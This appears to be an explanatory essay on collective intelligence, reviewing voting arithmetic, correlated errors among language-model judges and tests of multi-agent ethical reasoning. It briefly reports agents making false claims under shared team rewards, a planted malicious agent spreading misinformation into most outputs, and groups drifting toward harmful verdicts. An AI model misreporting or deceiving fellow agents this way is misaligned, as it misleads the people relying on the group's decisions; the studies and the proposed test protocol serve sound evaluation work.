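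*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies of 699 people working in groups. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. A group's score on this factor predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer (correlation 0.52), but its members' average intelligence did not. The second study, of 152 groups, gave similar results. Groups scored higher when members were better at reading emotions from people's eyes and when they shared speaking turns more evenly.

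Other researchers disputed this. Bates and Gupta, in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking had no effect. In the same year, Credé and Howardson questioned whether the original data supported a single factor. Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and found the factor again, but it depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. The factor probably exists in human groups, but its causes are still in dispute.

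The general factor is less useful for judging a battery pool, because it comes from comparing many groups on many tasks and a designer with one pool can't calculate it. It is also a weak guide to ethics. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, scores on the moral reasoning task correlated with the factor at only 0.42, compared with 0.86 for abstract puzzles.

### What the group has to beat

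Comparing a group with its average member makes almost any group look good. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, which beats the 70% average, but asking only the best agent would do better, at 90%.

Language-model teams often perform worse than their best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports performance losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the best member, even when the teams were told who the expert was. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

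A group also uses more computation than one agent, which could have spent the extra on thinking longer or trying again. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, correct for this with an "equal-budget ladder". They divide the tokens (units of text) that the group generates by the average that one agent generates working alone. The result, *n*, is how many independent agents the group's budget would pay for. The group then has to beat three baselines in turn:

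1. a single agent
2. a majority vote of *n* independent agents
3. the share of questions that at least one of the *n* agents gets right

The last baseline is very demanding because nobody would know in advance which agent to believe. No method of choosing among the independent answers can score higher, so a group that does must have produced some right answers through interaction.

### The arithmetic of voting

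The usual argument for asking several judges is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Small changes to the assumptions remove much of the gain or reverse it:

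| Three judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 78.4% |
| Identical, right 70% of the time | 70.0% |
| Each right 70% of the time, but a shared source of error decides half the cases | 74.2% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 35.2% |

Shared errors reduce the number of effective votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges count as about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. In the third row, φ is 0.5, so three judges count as about 1.5 votes.

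In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

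Kohli used the same items to pick the best judge and to measure its accuracy, which slightly overstates that accuracy. Kohli also counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people rejected.

But the same pattern appears in law, where answers are less subjective. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

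In the battery pool, then, installing four copies of one reasoner adds consistency but no accuracy. A logic program always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts, so extra copies can help only if they receive different evidence, for example from separate meters. Even different reasoners may all be wrong if they use the same forecast. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a basic tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Agents that share a forecast may vote independently given that forecast. But on a night when the forecast is misleading, each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

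### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger case for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their agents search a ring of 2,000 random numbers for a high one. Each agent has three step sizes and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher number. In a team, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher number. A team of ten agents picked at random beat a team of the ten best individuals by about two points on a scale of 100. The best agents used similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

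They also proved that a large enough random group will almost surely beat an equally large group of the best agents, if both are drawn from a large enough pool. The theorem assumes that no agent always solves the problem and that any solution short of the best can be improved by some agent.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has little content because its assumptions turn the group of "best" agents into copies of one agent. A group that always has a member who can improve the current solution must then beat a group that gets stuck. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues changed the simulation so that neighbouring numbers were similar rather than random. Skill on one problem then carried over to others, and teams of the best agents often won. Diversity helps when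 members get stuck in different places, but it may not make up for a lack of skill.

Diversity can also help teams of language models, because their errors are correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a team chosen only for accuracy may contain little diversity. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ensembles on all ten benchmarks. The gains were modest, at most 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

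### What accuracy means for a moral question

All of this arithmetic assumes that a correct answer exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. The question "Is the backup battery empty?" has a correct answer, but philosophers disagree about whether "Does need create a duty to share?" has one. If it doesn't, adding diverse reasoners can make the verdict more representative but not more accurate.

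A tester doesn't have to settle that question, but must say which standard the word "accuracy" refers to. It could mean:

- **Getting the facts right.** Many moral disputes turn on a fact, and the jury arithmetic applies to it directly.
- **Following the adopted code.** If the pool has written rules, a solver or a careful person can derive the right verdict from them. A group can be accurate in this sense and still follow a bad code.
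- **Matching human judgment.** This works best where almost everyone agrees. On contested cases, a tester should report how far the group's verdicts resemble the spread of human opinion, because treating 51% of people as the correct answer makes little sense.

Where none of these is available, a tester can still look for contradictions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates language models' moral answers into logic to find them. In one example, a model's answers support giving every community equal access to library services and also treat favouring the busiest branches as justifiable. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, though, because a purely selfish agent can be consistent.

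### When several language-model agents beat one

Differences in who holds the information explain the seemingly contradictory results for language-model groups. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. An agent's message is derived from what the agent has seen, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the original material does. One agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly therefore does at least as well as a team that passes summaries. In the paper's tests on questions that require several linked facts, a single agent matched or beat five team designs at every thinking budget except the smallest, where the models did hardly any reasoning.

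The proof assumes that an agent "uses it perfectly", but agents can lose track of long or noisy material, so splitting the work may help. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a chain of agents, each handling five steps of a bookkeeping task, outperformed one continuous agent at every length tested.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computation the same. Teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every team design did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to lose when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Single agents have improved greatly since then, so they may now pass that threshold on many more tasks. The statistical model behind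 these patterns explained only 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations.

Adding agents doesn't fix a poor design. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose to a peak and then fell as the team grew, while token use rose with the square of team size. To study why teams fail, Cemri and colleagues sorted 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). These fall under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results.

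A group has the most to gain when no single agent can see all the facts, as in the battery pool. He et al. gave four agents different parts of the evidence for 65 decisions. The facts all four shared pointed to a wrong answer. The last column shows how often at least one independent agent was right for the same number of tokens.

| What the agents exchanged | Group accuracy | At least one independent agent right |
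|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, for two rounds | 69% | 70% |
| Everyone's facts, with comments | 88% | 69% |
| Only their own private facts | 96% | 65% |

One agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%. Forwarding facts had therefore let the group overcome the division of information, but the group did hardly better than this single agent. On hard science questions where every agent saw the same text, groups of agents running the same model didn't measurably beat one agent.

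### How ethical reasoning could help

None of the published trials discussed here has measured whether a formal ethical reasoner makes a group more intelligent. The evidence is about behaviour that such a reasoner could require.

Honest reporting has the strongest support. A rule such as "pass on the facts that only you hold before you give an opinion" would make the two-round debate in the table resemble the condition in the last row. But the experiment tested the format of the messages, and its agents had no motive to lie. A selfish battery agent does have a motive, and a duty to report honestly is useful only if the agent follows it even when it would benefit from lying.

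Some evidence also supports sharing credit fairly. He and colleagues trained four agents to find contradictions in a collection of documents. When every agent received the team's score as its reward, the share of reported contradictions that were real fell from 33% to 15%, because an agent gained from its lucky guesses while its teammates shared the penalty for its wrong ones. The researchers then rewarded each agent by its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the team could form. Under this rule, two agents that report the same finding split the credit, and a false claim counts against the agent that made it. The share of reports that were real contradictions rose to 58%. A formal reasoner could apply this rule as a principle of fairness, although a designer could also build it into the training without any ethical reasoning.

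The evidence for protecting dissent is thinner. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from peers made a correct minority view disappear. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) told agents to be stubborn. The agents disagreed for longer but mentioned hardly any more of the relevant facts. This suggests that a rule should protect the evidence behind a minority view as well as the minority's vote.

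Protecting dissenters also protects liars. When Wan and colleagues added one malicious agent to a discussion, its misinformation appeared in 59% of the final outputs. The other agents cannot always tell an honest dissenter from a dishonest one, so they need a way to check what dissenters report.

### How ethical reasoning could hurt

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. In an experiment by He and colleagues, agents that organised themselves spent about two-thirds of their tokens on coordination. Ethical discussion would add to this, though a small logic program that checks finished plans would add little.

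Suppose any one of four reasoners can veto a plan. Each wrongly vetoes 5% of good plans and misses 30% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent. The group then blocks 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of good plans, and misses 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of harmful ones. Four copies of one reasoner would all make the same mistakes, so they would block 5% of good plans and miss 30% of harmful ones. Diverse vetoes therefore suit decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, but in routine tasks such as scheduling laundry, they block too many good plans.

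Forbidding an option can't improve the best plan available to a group, but it may stop the group from choosing a worse one. Rules about information need particular care. For example, a privacy rule should still let an agent report that its household needs power, because that is the most important fact for the pool to have.

Enforced agreement may be the most serious danger, because it looks like success. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time. If two of them simply adopt the first speaker's view, the group is no more accurate than one judge. To track what happens to facts as agents converge, Wan and colleagues gave each agent an initial position and some of the facts about a moral dilemma or news story. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's message. An agent may leave out a fact because everyone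 has already heard it, so these figures overstate how much the group forgot. But discussion itself caused much of the loss. On news stories, GPT-4.1 agents dropped 68% of the important facts when they talked, compared with 19% when they wrote three rounds alone.

### How discussion changes moral verdicts

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six language models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds, and each agent rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. On personal dilemmas, which involve harming somebody directly, groups were more accepting, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.8 times those for an agent alone. All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. On impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch,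 the ratings did not change significantly.

Earlier experiments had found a similar shift in human groups, and one traced it to greater sensitivity to consequences. The explanation for language models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial overall, but none of their results for individual models shows a significant increase in impartiality. Five of the six models became more willing to use harm as a means.

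A utilitarian would welcome this shift, so it is not necessarily an error. It is still a concern because a developer who tested one copy and approved its ethics would have deployed a group with different ethics, which nobody chose. In the battery pool, the risk is that agents persuade one another to cut power to the medical device to heat three other homes. These results don't predict that this would happen, however, because cutting power through a shared pool is closer to an impersonal dilemma.

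The order in which models answer can also affect how often they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round in 66% of cases. When they took turns, they did so in nearly 90% of cases if Claude went first, but in only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict after answering independently, but it tended to follow a verdict it had seen before answering. Newer models may behave differently, but a tester should check whether the order of answers affects agreement before treating agreement as evidence.

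Some changes are clearly for the worse. Wan and colleagues gave a group uncontroversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group got 19.2% wrong. Because the test used only cases the single model got right, the group could match it but never beat it. The same model would probably have got some of these cases wrong on a second attempt too, and the test needed to compare the group's errors with those.

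A formal reasoner makes such shifts easier to detect. Its verdict should change only if it receives a new fact or somebody changes a rule, so researchers can use a log to trace the cause of every change. If the verdict changes after a discussion that added no facts and changed no rules, there is an error, most likely in how the language model translated messages into premises.

### A test protocol

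Someone who has to judge such a system can use the following procedure.

1. **Choose several kinds of task.** For the battery pool, these could be forecasting demand, planning a week's charging and deciding claims for exemption. In some cases, every agent should see all the facts. In others, one agent alone should hold a decisive fact.
2. **Fix the standard beforehand.** Write down the correct answer to each factual question and the verdict that the pool's code implies. Keep contested moral cases in a separate set, and report shifts and contradictions on them instead of accuracy.
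3. **Equalise the cost.** Give every condition the same budget, counting messages, failed attempts and the reasoner's own work. A logic program uses no tokens, so compare money and waiting time as well.
4. **Record private verdicts first.** Each agent should commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Then vary the speaking order at random.
5. **Run the full system and its rivals on the same cases.** The full system here is a group of four agents with different ethical reasoners.

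| Rival | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Best member alone, chosen on separate cases | Whether the group is worth having |
| One agent with all the facts and the whole budget | What dividing the work costs or gains |
| Independent agents that vote | Whether interaction helps |
| The same group without ethical reasoners | Whether the reasoners help |
| The same group with four copies of one reasoner | Whether different reasoners help |
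| A group whose only rule is to forward facts first | Whether honest reporting explains the gain |

In a real pool, privacy may prevent any one agent from having all the facts. The tester should still test an agent that has all the facts, using invented data, because this shows how much ability the pool loses by keeping facts private.

Besides task success and accuracy, the tester should count how often discussion corrects a wrong majority and how often it overturns a right minority. Other useful measures are the number of effective votes, the share of decisive facts that reach the final decision, and the number of harmless plans that the reasoners veto. The tester should also plant a liar in some groups to see whether the rules protect honest agents or make them easier to fool.

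A tester needs about 230 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 70% to 78.4% in the jury example, if the single judge and the majority answer the same cases. If they answer different cases, each needs about 420. If a shared source of error decides half the cases, the gain shrinks to 4.2 points, and the tester needs about 465 cases that both the judge and the majority answer.

The group with reasoners may beat the group without them but lose to its own best member. The reasoners are then useful even though the group isn't, so the designer should let the best agent make the plan and keep the other households' reasoners to check it for harm.
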